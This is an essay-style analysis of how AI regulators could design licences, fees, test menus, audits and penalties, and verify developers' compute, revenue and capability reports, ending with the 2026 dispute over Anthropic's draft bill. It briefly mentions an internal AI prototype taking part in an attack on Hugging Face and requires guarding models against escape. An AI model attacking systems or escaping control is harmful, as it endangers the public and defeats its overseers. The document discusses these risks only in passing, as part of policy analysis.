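Suppose the fee is $10 million and the licence is worth $100 million if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails.

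| Developer's model | Chance of passing | Expected earnings | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant | 8% | $8 million | −$2 million |
| Compliant | 60% | $60 million | $50 million |

The non-compliant developer stays out and the compliant one enters, without the regulator asking either about its model. This works only if the chance that a non-compliant model passes is no higher than the fee divided by the licence's maximum value, which is 10% here. If the licence were worth $200 million, the non-compliant developer would expect a $6 million profit and enter.

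This gives regulators a reason besides ability to pay for charging large developers more. Suppose a licence is worth a year's revenue and non-compliant models pass the test 1% of the time. The fee then has to be at least $200 million for A and $6 million for D, or about 1.3% and 1.5% of their R&D budgets. A flat fee of $6 million would deter D, but not A, from submitting a non-compliant model.

C has no sales, so a licence to sell would not constrain it. The licence would also not cover models that a developer uses only internally, and an internal prototype took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator would need to require a licence for training or internal use as well.

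A good model can fail a single test by bad luck, so the paper also describes a licence whose value changes with each test result. Suppose the rules require a pass rate above 75% and the regulator runs ten tests. The developer pays a $10 million fee for a licence that starts at the same value. Each pass raises the licence's value by 25%, and each failure cuts it by 75%. A developer whose model has a true pass rate of 75% can expect a final value of $10 million, which only covers the fee, while one whose model has a pass rate of 90% can expect about $40 million.

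Even the better developer has a 26% chance of finishing with less than it paid, because two failures are enough to wipe out its gains. If it chooses lower stakes, such as a 10% rise for each pass and a 30% cut for each failure, its chance of a loss drops to 7%, but its expected licence value also drops, to $18 million. A cautious developer, or one with little money, would probably choose the lower stakes.

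The paper tested a licence of this kind on two image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. The first relied too heavily on the picture's background, which the second was better at ignoring. With a fee of 15 and a maximum value of 250, the second classifier's licence grew to the maximum, while the first never earned back its fee.

### Why mixing two bad models can defeat a licence

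These licences can separate compliant from non-compliant developers only if every random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. (In mathematical terms, the set of non-compliant evidence distributions has to be closed and convex.)

Suppose a model must refuse more than 75% of dangerous biology requests and more than 75% of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses every biology request but only 60% of hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Each model fails one requirement. Without improving either model, the developer can meet both requirements by sending each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, because the combined service then refuses 80% of each kind.

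A regulator that wants to exclude this mixture has to raise the standard. In the example, it would have to require an average refusal rate above 87.5% across the two kinds of request. No mixture of non-compliant models can meet that standard, but neither can a single model that refuses 80% of each kind. The regulator has to admit the mixture, exclude the single model, or write the rule as a single average from the start. Most safety rules are checklists in which a model must pass every item, and rules of this kind cause the problem.

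### Letting developers choose how strict their test is

Some developers have better reason than others to believe their model is safe. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows how a regulator can give each developer a suitable test without knowing what the developer believes. The paper's main example is drug approval, where a company knows more than the regulator about whether its drug is likely to work.

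Suppose approval is worth $100 million and the regulator has two tests. The strict test passes 40% of safe models and 1% of unsafe ones. The lenient test passes 80% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. One developer is 90% sure its model is safe, and another is 50% sure. The regulator charges $20 million for the strict test and $50 million for the lenient one.

| Expected profit | Strict test, $20 million | Lenient test, $50 million |
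|---|---|---|
| Confident developer | $16.1 million | $23 million |
| Doubtful developer | $0.5 million | −$5 million |

Confident developers choose the lenient test because their models are likely to be safe, and safe models gain most from leniency. Doubtful developers choose the strict test. If both groups' beliefs are accurate, about 1.4% of the confident developers' approved models are unsafe, compared with about 2.4% of the doubtful developers'. Giving everyone the lenient test would raise the doubtful developers' figure to 11%, while giving everyone the strict test would reject 60% of the confident developers' safe models.

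As with the earlier menu of safeguards, the easier option must carry a higher fee. Any surcharge between $24.5 million and $36.9 million would lead the two developers to choose different options, provided the fees didn't drive either of them out.

Shi and colleagues show that a menu of contracts can cost almost no more than a single contract when the regulator controls the rewards as well as the fees and tests. AI regulators would rarely have that control, because customers decide what an approved model earns. With the reward fixed, a menu works only if making the test more lenient helps safe models more than unsafe ones. In the example, leniency raises a safe model's chance of passing by 40 percentage points and an unsafe model's by nine. If both chances rose equally, the two developers would value leniency equally and no surcharge could separate them.

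The regulator must also know how often safe and unsafe models pass each test. Drug regulators can estimate this from the size of a trial, but AI regulators have much less information to base an estimate on. Shi and colleagues also assume that applicants can't influence the result once they have entered, which is a strong assumption when a developer could train its model on similar tests.

### What each design demands

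| Design | What the regulator must observe | Who bears the risk | Can a cash-poor developer take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradable permits | Compute used and permits held | Developers, if permit prices rise; the public, if compute is a poor guide to danger | Yes, with enough free permits |
| Compliance auction | Each model's compliance, accurately enough to rank models | Developers, who may spend heavily and win no reward | Only if it can pay for compliance before release |
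| Test-based licence | Test results and the most a licence could be worth | Compliant developers that fail by bad luck; the public, when a bad model passes | Only if it can raise the fee |
| Menu of tests | Test results and how often safe and unsafe models pass | Applicants that pay and fail; the public, when a bad model passes | Perhaps only by taking the strict test |

Permits are the easiest of the four designs to run, since the regulator only has to measure compute, but they have the weakest connection to safety. They are also the only design that sorts developers by a cost of complying. The two test-based designs target dangerous models directly, but they depend heavily on the tests being good. The three designs that judge a model's safety all require developers to pay before the model has earned any money. The $50 million lenient test would take an eighth of D's R&D budget, so D might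 have to choose the strict test even if it were sure its model was safe, and the regulator would then be sorting developers partly by wealth.

Letting poor developers pay out of later sales, as with the earlier menu, would defeat a test-based licence. The fee deters developers of bad models only because they lose it when they fail. If a developer owed the $10 million fee only after passing, the non-compliant developer with an 8% chance of passing would risk nothing and expect a profit of $7.2 million, so it would enter.

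A loan avoids this problem if the developer has to repay it whatever the test result. The lender would lose money if a developer failed the test and went bankrupt, so it would have an incentive to examine the model first. A government guarantee would make such loans easier to get but would remove much of that incentive.

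## Checking what developers report

Every design so far depends on figures that regulators get mostly from developers: how much compute they used, what they earned, what compliance cost them and how their models performed in tests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes California's frontier law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify their claims. Some of the four figures are much easier to verify than others.

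| Figure | Who holds the evidence | Outside check | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and its cloud providers | Chip-hours on invoices | Which operations to count |
| Revenue | The developer, its accountants and the tax authority | Audited accounts | Which affiliates and which sales to count |
| Compliance cost | The developer | Invoices for outside work, other companies' costs | Staff time, shared costs and delay |
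| Capability | The developer | Independent tests | Tests that miss what the model can do |

### Training compute

Suppose a developer reports 9×10^24 FLOP, slightly below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and its cloud invoices show 20,000 A100 chips running for eight weeks. At full speed, those chips could perform about 3×10^25 operations. If they ran at 30% to 50% of full speed, the total was between 9×10^24 and 1.5×10^25. The invoices therefore prove that the training compute was below 10^26 FLOP but leave open whether it was above 10^25. To settle that, an inspector needs the developer's logs of how fast the chips ran, or the number of parameters and training tokens, which give a second estimate.

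A developer that owns its chips has no rental invoices. Purchase records and electricity bills can show roughly how much computing it could have done, but not how much went into a particular model.

The EU's 30% tolerance for error matters most near the threshold. A developer whose true total is 1.4×10^25 could report 9.8×10^24 and stay within the tolerance. The Commission could prevent this by requiring a notification from any developer whose estimate exceeds 7×10^24, because a developer could estimate that little for a model whose true total is exactly 10^25. Some developers below the threshold would then have to notify too, but sending a notification costs little.

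Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, even if training is still under way. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before a large pre-training run begins. A developer that plans to use 9×10^24 FLOP and then decides to extend the run to 1.1×10^25 has two weeks from that decision to notify the Commission.

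Disagreement about which operations to count can cause much larger errors than imprecise measurement. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training the model's more powerful teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Suppose D uses 2×10^25 FLOP on abandoned runs, 5×10^25 on a teacher and 4×10^25 on the final run of its next model. Counting the whole project instead of only the final run raises the total from 4×10^25 to 1.1×10^26, enough to bring D under the American frontier laws.

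The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published accounting guidelines in 2024 that count only end-to-end training and leave out abandoned branches and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then move much of their work into the exempt categories, and they propose seven principles instead.

| Principle | Reason |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on the project | Developers can't hide work in abandoned runs or a teacher model |
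| Leave out free, open resources | Nobody may know how much compute went into them |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Safety work shouldn't push a developer over a threshold |
| Accept reasonable estimates | A developer can't see the compute behind another company's model |
| Require an itemised report | An auditor can check each estimate and exclusion |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | A developer that hides one may still be caught by the other |
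| Update the rules regularly | Training methods change |

Two of the exclusions could become loopholes. A developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and claim that it was a free resource whose compute should not count. Casper and colleagues suggest counting the compute behind anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before the project began.

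The exclusion for safety work is harder to check. It would cover filtering child abuse material from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests and testing for national security risks, but developers may also describe work as safety research when it makes the model more capable. Suppose D's total is 1.05×10^26 FLOP and D claims that 6×10^24 of it served only to teach refusals. Excluding that compute would put D below the 10^26 threshold, so an inspector would have to judge the purpose of the training as well as its size. Casper and colleagues would require a written justification that an auditor can check. A cap on the exclusion would also help. If developers could exclude at most 2% of their total, D would stay above the threshold whatever it claimed.

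A regulator can use costs as a cross-check when compute can't be observed directly. If a developer pays $10 million for training data generated by another company's model, the developer doesn't know how many operations that took, but the invoice shows the price. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, $10 million buys about 1.4×10^25 FLOP, which gives the regulator a rough upper limit on the compute used.

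Inspectors should start with developers that report totals just below a threshold. From outside, a developer that undercounted its compute looks the same as one that trained a smaller model to stay below the threshold.

### Revenue and company size

A company's total revenue is fairly easy to verify because its accountants and the tax authority already have the figure. Verification is harder when a rule counts only part of that revenue, as Anthropic's framework does by using revenue from AI. Suppose a software company earns $1.08 billion from an office subscription that includes an AI assistant. Attributing 40% of the price to the assistant gives AI revenue of $432 million, while attributing 50% gives $540 million, which is above the $500 million threshold. Ordinary audited accounts don't have to include either figure.

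The state laws avoid that problem by counting all revenue, but they also count affiliates' revenue, so the state needs to know who owns whom. New York collects ownership information only from large frontier developers. A company that wrongly leaves out its parent's revenue and concludes it is small won't file the ownership statement that would reveal the mistake.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has years of evidence on how often companies report their size incorrectly. Companies pay ECHA a fee to register the chemicals they make or import, and smaller companies get a discount. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* (2025) sets the fee for registering more than 1,000 tonnes of a substance at €40,270 for a large company and €1,685 for a "micro" enterprise, the smallest category.

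ECHA let companies declare their own size and checked some of the declarations afterwards. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Bericht über die Jahresrechnung 2019 der Europäischen Chemikalienagentur (ECHA)*, 26% of companies had claimed to be small or medium-sized since registration began in 2009. Half of the claims that ECHA had checked by the end of 2019 were wrong and had led to lower fees. By then, ECHA had invoiced and collected €32.2 million in fee corrections and administrative charges.

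The 50% applies only to the companies that ECHA checked, and the Court of Auditors doesn't say how many there were. The European Parliament's *2017 discharge* (2018) explains that ECHA gave priority to companies with the most registrations in the highest tonnage band. These companies had the most to gain from a false claim, so the error rate among other small companies may have been lower.

Many of the wrong claims were probably honest mistakes. The EU's definition of a small company is complicated, partly because it can count the staff and finances of linked businesses. In its *European Chemicals Agency report on the follow-up to the 2018 budgetary discharge* (2020), ECHA objected to the Parliament's use of the word "fraudulent" and blamed the complexity of the definition as well as the financial incentive. It had given companies more guidance over the years, and the share of wrong claims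 fell from 80% in 2011 to 35% in 2019. Guidance may not explain the whole improvement, since ECHA checked different companies each year.

Checking afterwards also left ECHA with debts to collect. At the end of 2017, companies still owed it €4.7 million, including €3.2 million in overdue administrative charges for wrong claims. ECHA had no power to enforce payment itself, so it hired local law firms to pursue the companies. It also had a long backlog of checks, which it has since reduced. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 408 completed checks and a delay of about a year between a company's registration and the start of a check.

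From February 5, 2027, a company will have to prove it is small before it gets the discount. It must apply at least two months before registering, and ECHA's decision will normally be valid for three years. ECHA may charge companies whose applications fail. The Commission says it originally allowed self-declaration because so many registrations arrived around the legal deadlines. AI regulators deal with far fewer companies, so they can avoid most of ECHA's collection problems by checking revenue and ownership before granting relief.

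### Compliance cost

An invoice proves what an outside auditor charged, but most other compliance costs leave no such evidence, and shared costs add to the uncertainty. Suppose D spends $6 million a year on a security team that protects both its model weights and its customers' data, and protecting the weights adds $2 million to the team's cost. D could report any compliance cost from $2 million to $6 million, and its accounts would support the figure.

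A regulator can check some kinds of reported spending against tax records. A developer near the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold has a reason to understate its research spending to the AI regulator, but a lower figure on its tax return would reduce any research credit it claims. The American research credit excludes work done abroad and several kinds of cost, so a company that works only on AI should normally report less research spending to the tax authority than to the AI regulator. If it reports $1.2 billion to the tax authority and $950 million to the AI regulator for the same three years, the regulator should ask why. Tax returns are confidential, so the law would have to give the regulator access or require developers to submit copies.

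The regulator can also use a standard cost table instead of asking developers for their individual costs. It lists the tasks that a rule requires, estimates how many hours each one takes and multiplies by a typical hourly cost. If the table allows 2,000 hours at $150 an hour for a safety framework, the regulator counts $300,000 for every developer. No developer can change that figure by exaggerating its own costs, although the industry as a whole might if the regulator based its estimates on a survey. Like the standard credits discussed earlier, though, the table doesn't account for differences between developers.

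Other companies' actual costs are another benchmark. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed "yardstick competition", in which a regulator bases what a firm receives on the costs of similar firms. For example, the regulator could pay each developer the average amount that the other three spent on their yearly outside audits.

| $ million | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own audit cost | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
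| Payment (average of the other three) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

D keeps the $0.6 million difference. It would gain nothing by reporting a cost of $2.8 million, because the cost it reports doesn't affect its own payment. If it found a cheaper auditor, it would keep the savings. This solves the problem with the credits discussed earlier, which rewarded developers for overstating costs and made them less careful with money.

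Yardsticks work best when firms are alike. In the example, A loses $1 million, perhaps only because it has more models to audit. Shleifer showed how a regulator could adjust for visible differences between firms, but four developers provide too little data to estimate the adjustment. The developers could also collude by each overstating their audit costs by $1 million, and each would then receive an extra $1 million. The method suits services that many other companies buy, such as security audits, because the regulator can add the prices that banks or hospitals pay to the comparison.

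### Capability

A developer can understate what its model can do without reporting a false result, by testing less thoroughly than it knows how to. Even an honest tester can miss a capability. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Both figures hold only if the tester knows how to get the model's best performance.

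Independent testers have less reason to want a low score than the developer does. They can also use tests that the developer hasn't seen and apply the same methods to every developer. But they usually have less time with the model and know less about how to get its best performance. Since a test can easily miss a capability but seldom indicates one that isn't there, a regulator should classify a model by the highest reliable score that either the developer or an outsider obtains.

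Anthropic, which would have to follow its own proposed rules, accepts that self-assessment isn't enough. Its framework would let an independent evaluator read the developer's unredacted risk report and question the company. The evaluator would then publish a review of the developer's reasoning and redactions, and say whether it disagreed with the overall risk assessment. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer freely.

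That freedom is worth less if the developer can hire a different evaluator next time. Anthropic calls this risk "evaluator shopping".

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions in three seasons each year.

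Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping measurements. Gujarat's rules already looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

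The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers randomly chose about half for a new system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

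Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's emissions were within the legal limit. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true share was 59%. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report compliance.

Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

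Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that their incentives mattered more than their personal honesty. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. For example, if a plant still chose its own auditor, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning business even with repeat checks.

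The audits in current AI laws look more like Gujarat's old system. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire their own auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would require the same of developers in its middle tier. The bill would also license the verifiers who assess the largest developers, but Gujarat certified its auditors too, and certification did not keep them honest.

Anthropic's framework is closer to the reformed system. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators' pay could come from a common industry fund. But the agencies would rate evaluators on qualities such as how rigorously they reason in public, and an evaluator could reason rigorously about measurements it had made up, so someone also needs to repeat a sample of the tests. Because there are so few frontier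 developers, it would make more sense to repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit than to repeat one audit in five.

Gujarat's success may be hard to match because pollution is easier to measure than AI safety. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar results, but experts can disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is adequate. Repeat checks therefore suit test scores and security controls better than overall judgments of risk. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that the profession is still immature.

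### How large the penalty has to be

An audit deters a false report only if the developer stands to lose enough when the auditor finds it. Write G for what the developer gains by lying, p for the probability of detection, and L for everything it loses on detection, including any repayment. A developer that cares only about its average profit will tell the truth if:

p × L ≥ G

In the earlier menu example, a low-cost developer could gain $4.5 million by claiming to have high costs. If the regulator audits one developer in four and always discovers the truth, a developer caught lying must lose at least $18 million for the penalty to deter false claims. That total includes giving back the $4.5 million, so the penalty on top must be at least $13.5 million, three times the gain. If an audit exposes only half of false claims, the total loss must double to at least $36 million.

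New York's fines are too low to meet this condition unless detection is very likely. Suppose a developer avoids paying a $3 million share of the regulator's costs for a year by not filing its disclosure statement. If the state then collects the $3 million and fines the developer $1,000 a day for that year, the developer loses $3.365 million. To save money, it will file only if it expects at least an 89% chance of detection. If the state can also charge a penalty equal to the unpaid share, the loss rises to $6.365 million and the required chance drops to 47%.

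The state could hardly overlook a company as large as A. The low fines matter more for a company that has slightly over $500 million in revenue and could plausibly claim to have less. If that company had $550 million in revenue, 5% of it from New York, an eight-week ban on operating there would put about $4.2 million in sales at risk.

ECHA has a better chance of deterring false claims because it checks more companies. At current fees, a large company that falsely claims to be a micro enterprise saves €38,585 on one registration above 1,000 tonnes. In 2020 ECHA aimed to check at least 60% of the small companies registering more than ten tonnes a year. At that rate, and if every check is accurate, a charge of about €25,700 on top of the unpaid fee would remove the incentive to lie.

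Regulators can't always set penalties as high as they like. ECHA's *Company size* lists a 2014 case about proportionality in which a company called Spraylat challenged an administrative charge from the agency. ECHA's *Verification of fee reductions* (2015) explains that the agency revised its charges the following year to reflect how much a company had gained from its wrong claim, which lowered some of them.

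Bankruptcy also limits how well penalties deter lying. A start-up with $9 million left can't lose $18 million, so deterring it from a lie worth $4.5 million requires at least a 50% chance of detection. The regulator would have to inspect poor developers more often than rich ones, which could add to the burden that relief was supposed to reduce. The regulator should therefore pay for the extra inspections.

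Heavy penalties also put honest developers at risk. If 2% of them each year lost $18 million over an innocent mistake, the expected annual cost would be $360,000 per developer. ECHA's experience suggests such mistakes can be common when definitions are complicated. A regulator can reserve the heavy penalty for deliberate deception and charge only the unpaid fee and interest for an honest error. Developers that lied will say they made a mistake, but an itemised report gives the regulator a record of how they reached their figures.

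The same condition applies to auditors. If a developer offers an auditor $100,000 to overlook a problem, and a repeat test has a one-in-five chance of exposing it, the auditor must stand to lose at least $500,000 if caught. The loss could come from a fine, or from losing future work if that work pays well enough.

Employees can raise the chance of detection without extra audits. Anthropic's framework would require developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels and would forbid retaliation against people who report concerns to the authorities in good faith. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an employee reveals a false cost claim, independently of the one-in-four audit. The chance of detection then rises from 25% to 47.5%, and the loss needed to deter the $4.5 million lie falls from $18 million to about $9.5 million.

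## Whether different rules for different developers are fair

People who agree about a developer's finances can still disagree about what the law should require of it, because they hold different principles of fairness. Five principles matter most here.

- **Equal duties:** every developer with a model above the threshold has the same obligations, whatever its finances.
- **Equal burden:** compliance costs and fees take the same share of every developer's means.
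- **Payment according to harm:** each developer pays for the damage its model can be expected to do to others.
- **Payment according to supervision:** each developer pays what the regulator spends on supervising it.
- **Equal protection:** nobody has to accept a higher risk because the developer that creates it is small, poor or new.

### Applying the principles to B and C

B and C have each trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP. B sells access to its model, while C has released nothing. Suppose that misuse by customers accounts for half the expected harm from a model on sale, and that the regulator spends $1.5 million a year supervising B and $0.5 million supervising C. The harm charge is $0.5 million per 10^25 FLOP, as before.

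| Principle | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| Equal burden (share of R&D budget) | Pays $1.9 million | Pays $6.4 million |
| Payment according to harm | Pays $10 million | Pays $5 million |
| Payment according to supervision | Pays $1.5 million | Pays $0.5 million |
| Equal protection | Must guard against theft, escape and misuse by customers | Must guard against theft and escape |

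The equal-burden figures come from dividing the four developers' total compliance costs in proportion to their R&D budgets. Those costs come to $58 million, or 0.32% of the combined budgets. For each developer to spend 0.32% of its own budget, A would have to pay the other three about $23 million a year. B's cost would fall from $10.6 million to $1.9 million, and C's from $12 million to $6.4 million. If the costs were divided by revenue instead, B would pay $0.8 million and C would pay nothing.

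Developer B should pay less than developer C if burdens are to be equal, but more if payment is based on harm or supervision. Developers can have both equal duties and equal burdens as long as somebody subsidises the poorer ones. The two conflict when a legislature lightens poorer developers' burden by removing some of their duties, which is also when equal protection is at stake.

Anthropic's framework would not let a regulator favour a developer on grounds unrelated to its models' dangerous capabilities or test record. Read literally, this would prevent the regulator from easing a developer's testing requirements because its budget is small. Yet the framework uses revenue and spending to decide which developers to cover.

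### The case for relief

A rule with high fixed costs can protect large companies from competition. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) predict that steep compliance costs would concentrate the AI market and leave consumers with fewer choices. If competition from B keeps A's prices 1% lower than they would otherwise be, A's customers save about $200 million a year, far more than B spends on compliance. Much of that saving is a transfer from A, but lower prices also let more people use the technology.

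Open research also has value, because a developer that publishes its model's weights lets outsiders study the model, find its flaws and build on it. Most of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, so the developer can't recover its compliance costs from them.

Start-ups may also look richer than they are because they build on other companies' work. Appenzeller and Perault discuss a small model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's open models. They estimate that the last training step cost under $1,000, but that the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. The larger figure may help a regulator judge what such a model can do, but it would be a very unfair measure of what a start-up that repeated the last step could afford.

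The argument about competition is strongest when compliance costs would put a developer out of business. A cost of 1.8% of its R&D budget probably wouldn't do that to B. When costs would force a developer to close, a grant or free testing tools could keep it open without removing safeguards, so the argument supports financial help more strongly than exemption.

### The case against relief

If a cyberattack shuts down a hospital, its patients suffer just as much whether the model that helped the attacker came from B or from A. They may be worse off if it came from B. American frontier laws treat $1 billion of damage as catastrophic. That is 5% of A's annual revenue but more than three times B's, so B would probably go bankrupt before compensating everyone. For the same reason, the threat of a lawsuit gives B less incentive to be careful. Compulsory insurance could reduce both problems, if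 insurers were willing to sell it.

Richard Pierce, an American scholar of administrative law, argued more broadly in *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998) that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harms that regulation is meant to prevent, including pollution, workplace injuries and discrimination. In his view, special treatment therefore helps the more harmful firms grow at the expense of the less harmful ones.

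One reply is that small firms may do more harm partly because the law already exempts them, so their record is weak evidence of how they would behave under the same rules. That explains the pattern but doesn't justify the exemptions. A better reply for AI is that Pierce's evidence comes from ordinary industries. The best-known AI incidents of 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the largest developers. Those incidents don't show that small developers are safer, since large ones run far more models and face more pressure to disclose what goes wrong.

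Steven Bradford, a scholar of business law, weighed the costs and benefits of exemptions for small firms in *Does Size Matter?* (2004). An exemption can be efficient if compliance is cheaper per unit for large firms, because a small firm then spends a lot to prevent a little harm. But officials have to decide who qualifies for an exemption, and firms may change their size or structure to get one.

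Under the earlier assumptions, this reasoning would exempt D, since its compliance would cost $10.4 million and prevent only $4 million of harm. But D would keep the savings while strangers bore the harm. D could pay $4 million a year into a compensation fund and still be $6.4 million better off, which would answer this objection for damage that money can repair, but not for deaths. Someone who believes in equal protection can therefore accept Bradford's reasoning about reporting formalities and still reject an exemption from testing for biological weapons.

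### When high costs come from neglect

Suppose two developers of the same size need the same security. One has spent $2 million a year on it for four years. The other has spent nothing and must now spend $8 million this year. If the regulator credits half of this year's security spending against the fee, the careful developer gets $1 million and the negligent one gets $4 million, even though its neglect has already exposed the public to extra risk for four years.

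The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished bad luck, for which people may deserve compensation, from the results of gambles they chose to take. A regulator can draw a similar line by estimating what a careful developer with the same kind of business would have to spend to comply if it had started preparing when the duty became foreseeable. The developer is responsible for any compliance costs above that amount.

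By this test, a new company has a reasonable claim to help with the cost of hiring its first safety testers, because it can't avoid that cost. A company that has to reconstruct records of its training data has a claim only if it had no reason to expect to need them. Companies also can't avoid duplicate paperwork for several governments.

Publishing model weights is harder to classify. A developer chooses to publish, and so takes on extra testing before release, but publishing also benefits outside researchers. A legislature could subsidise that testing as it subsidises other research, but it shouldn't waive the testing, because the developer can't recall the weights if it finds a danger later.

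The distinction between choice and luck should affect only who pays. The people at risk from a badly secured model didn't cause the neglect, and they need the security even if the developer can't afford it. A loan would spread the cost without rewarding the delay. If nobody will lend the money, the developer should stop running the model until it fixes the problem.

### The 2026 dispute over a threshold of 10^25

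In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, objected the next day. He acknowledged that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

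The argument resumed on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a law that would let the government halt dangerous AI development, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Sacks replied that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), smaller companies would have to pay for rules meant for more advanced systems, while richer laboratories could easily absorb the cost. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion article that agrees with Sacks, quotes a further objection that a start-up that fine-tunes an open model of that size would "presumably" take on the full set of duties.

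Kaplan's disclosure four days later undermined the first part of this argument. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a threshold of 10^27 would miss nearly all of them. It would also miss A's model.

The reply to the second part is that compute is only one of the conditions in Anthropic's June framework, which covers a developer only if its annual AI revenue also exceeds $500 million or its AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic has long answered such charges by pointing to relief for small companies. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in October 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic also cited the exemption for smaller companies as one reason for endorsing California's SB 53.

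This reply applies to the draft bill only if the bill contains the same revenue-or-spending test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the test as part of the framework but mentions no such test in the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The test therefore probably carried over, but this isn't certain because the two documents differ elsewhere. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers the bill weaker than the framework, as does Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

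Anthropic's most detailed defence of the draft didn't settle the matter either, because it didn't address start-ups. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, responded to four criticisms, which thezvi reproduces. They concerned state laws, the power to block models, the level of risk that triggers that power, and the lessons of the summer's incidents.

A threshold of 10^25 alone covers all four hypothetical developers, but adding the test exempts B. The test would also exempt a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget, regardless of how the law counted the compute used to train an open model that the start-up fine-tuned.

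Sacks's point about fine-tuning applies better to the FRONTIER Act, which counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and has no revenue test for its bottom tier. A start-up that slightly modified an open model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP could arguably become a frontier developer. It would then have to write release reports and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Congress could prevent this by adopting the EU's one-third rule for modified models.

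Sacks predicted what would happen "eventually," so future training prices also matter. Training with 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. If the price halves every two years, the same training run will cost under $2 million in four years, and the compute test will exclude few serious software companies. The other test would still exclude start-ups, but many established companies with $500 million in AI revenue could come under the rules.

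With the financial test in place, Sacks's charge is strongest for a company like D. D is large enough to fall under the framework, but compliance takes 2.6% of its R&D budget, compared with 0.17% of A's. D is also the kind of mid-sized rival that A would most like to slow down.

### Who writes the rules

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this purpose, for example to keep out new competitors. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints a September post in which Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting evaluators to police rivals that weren't at the frontier.

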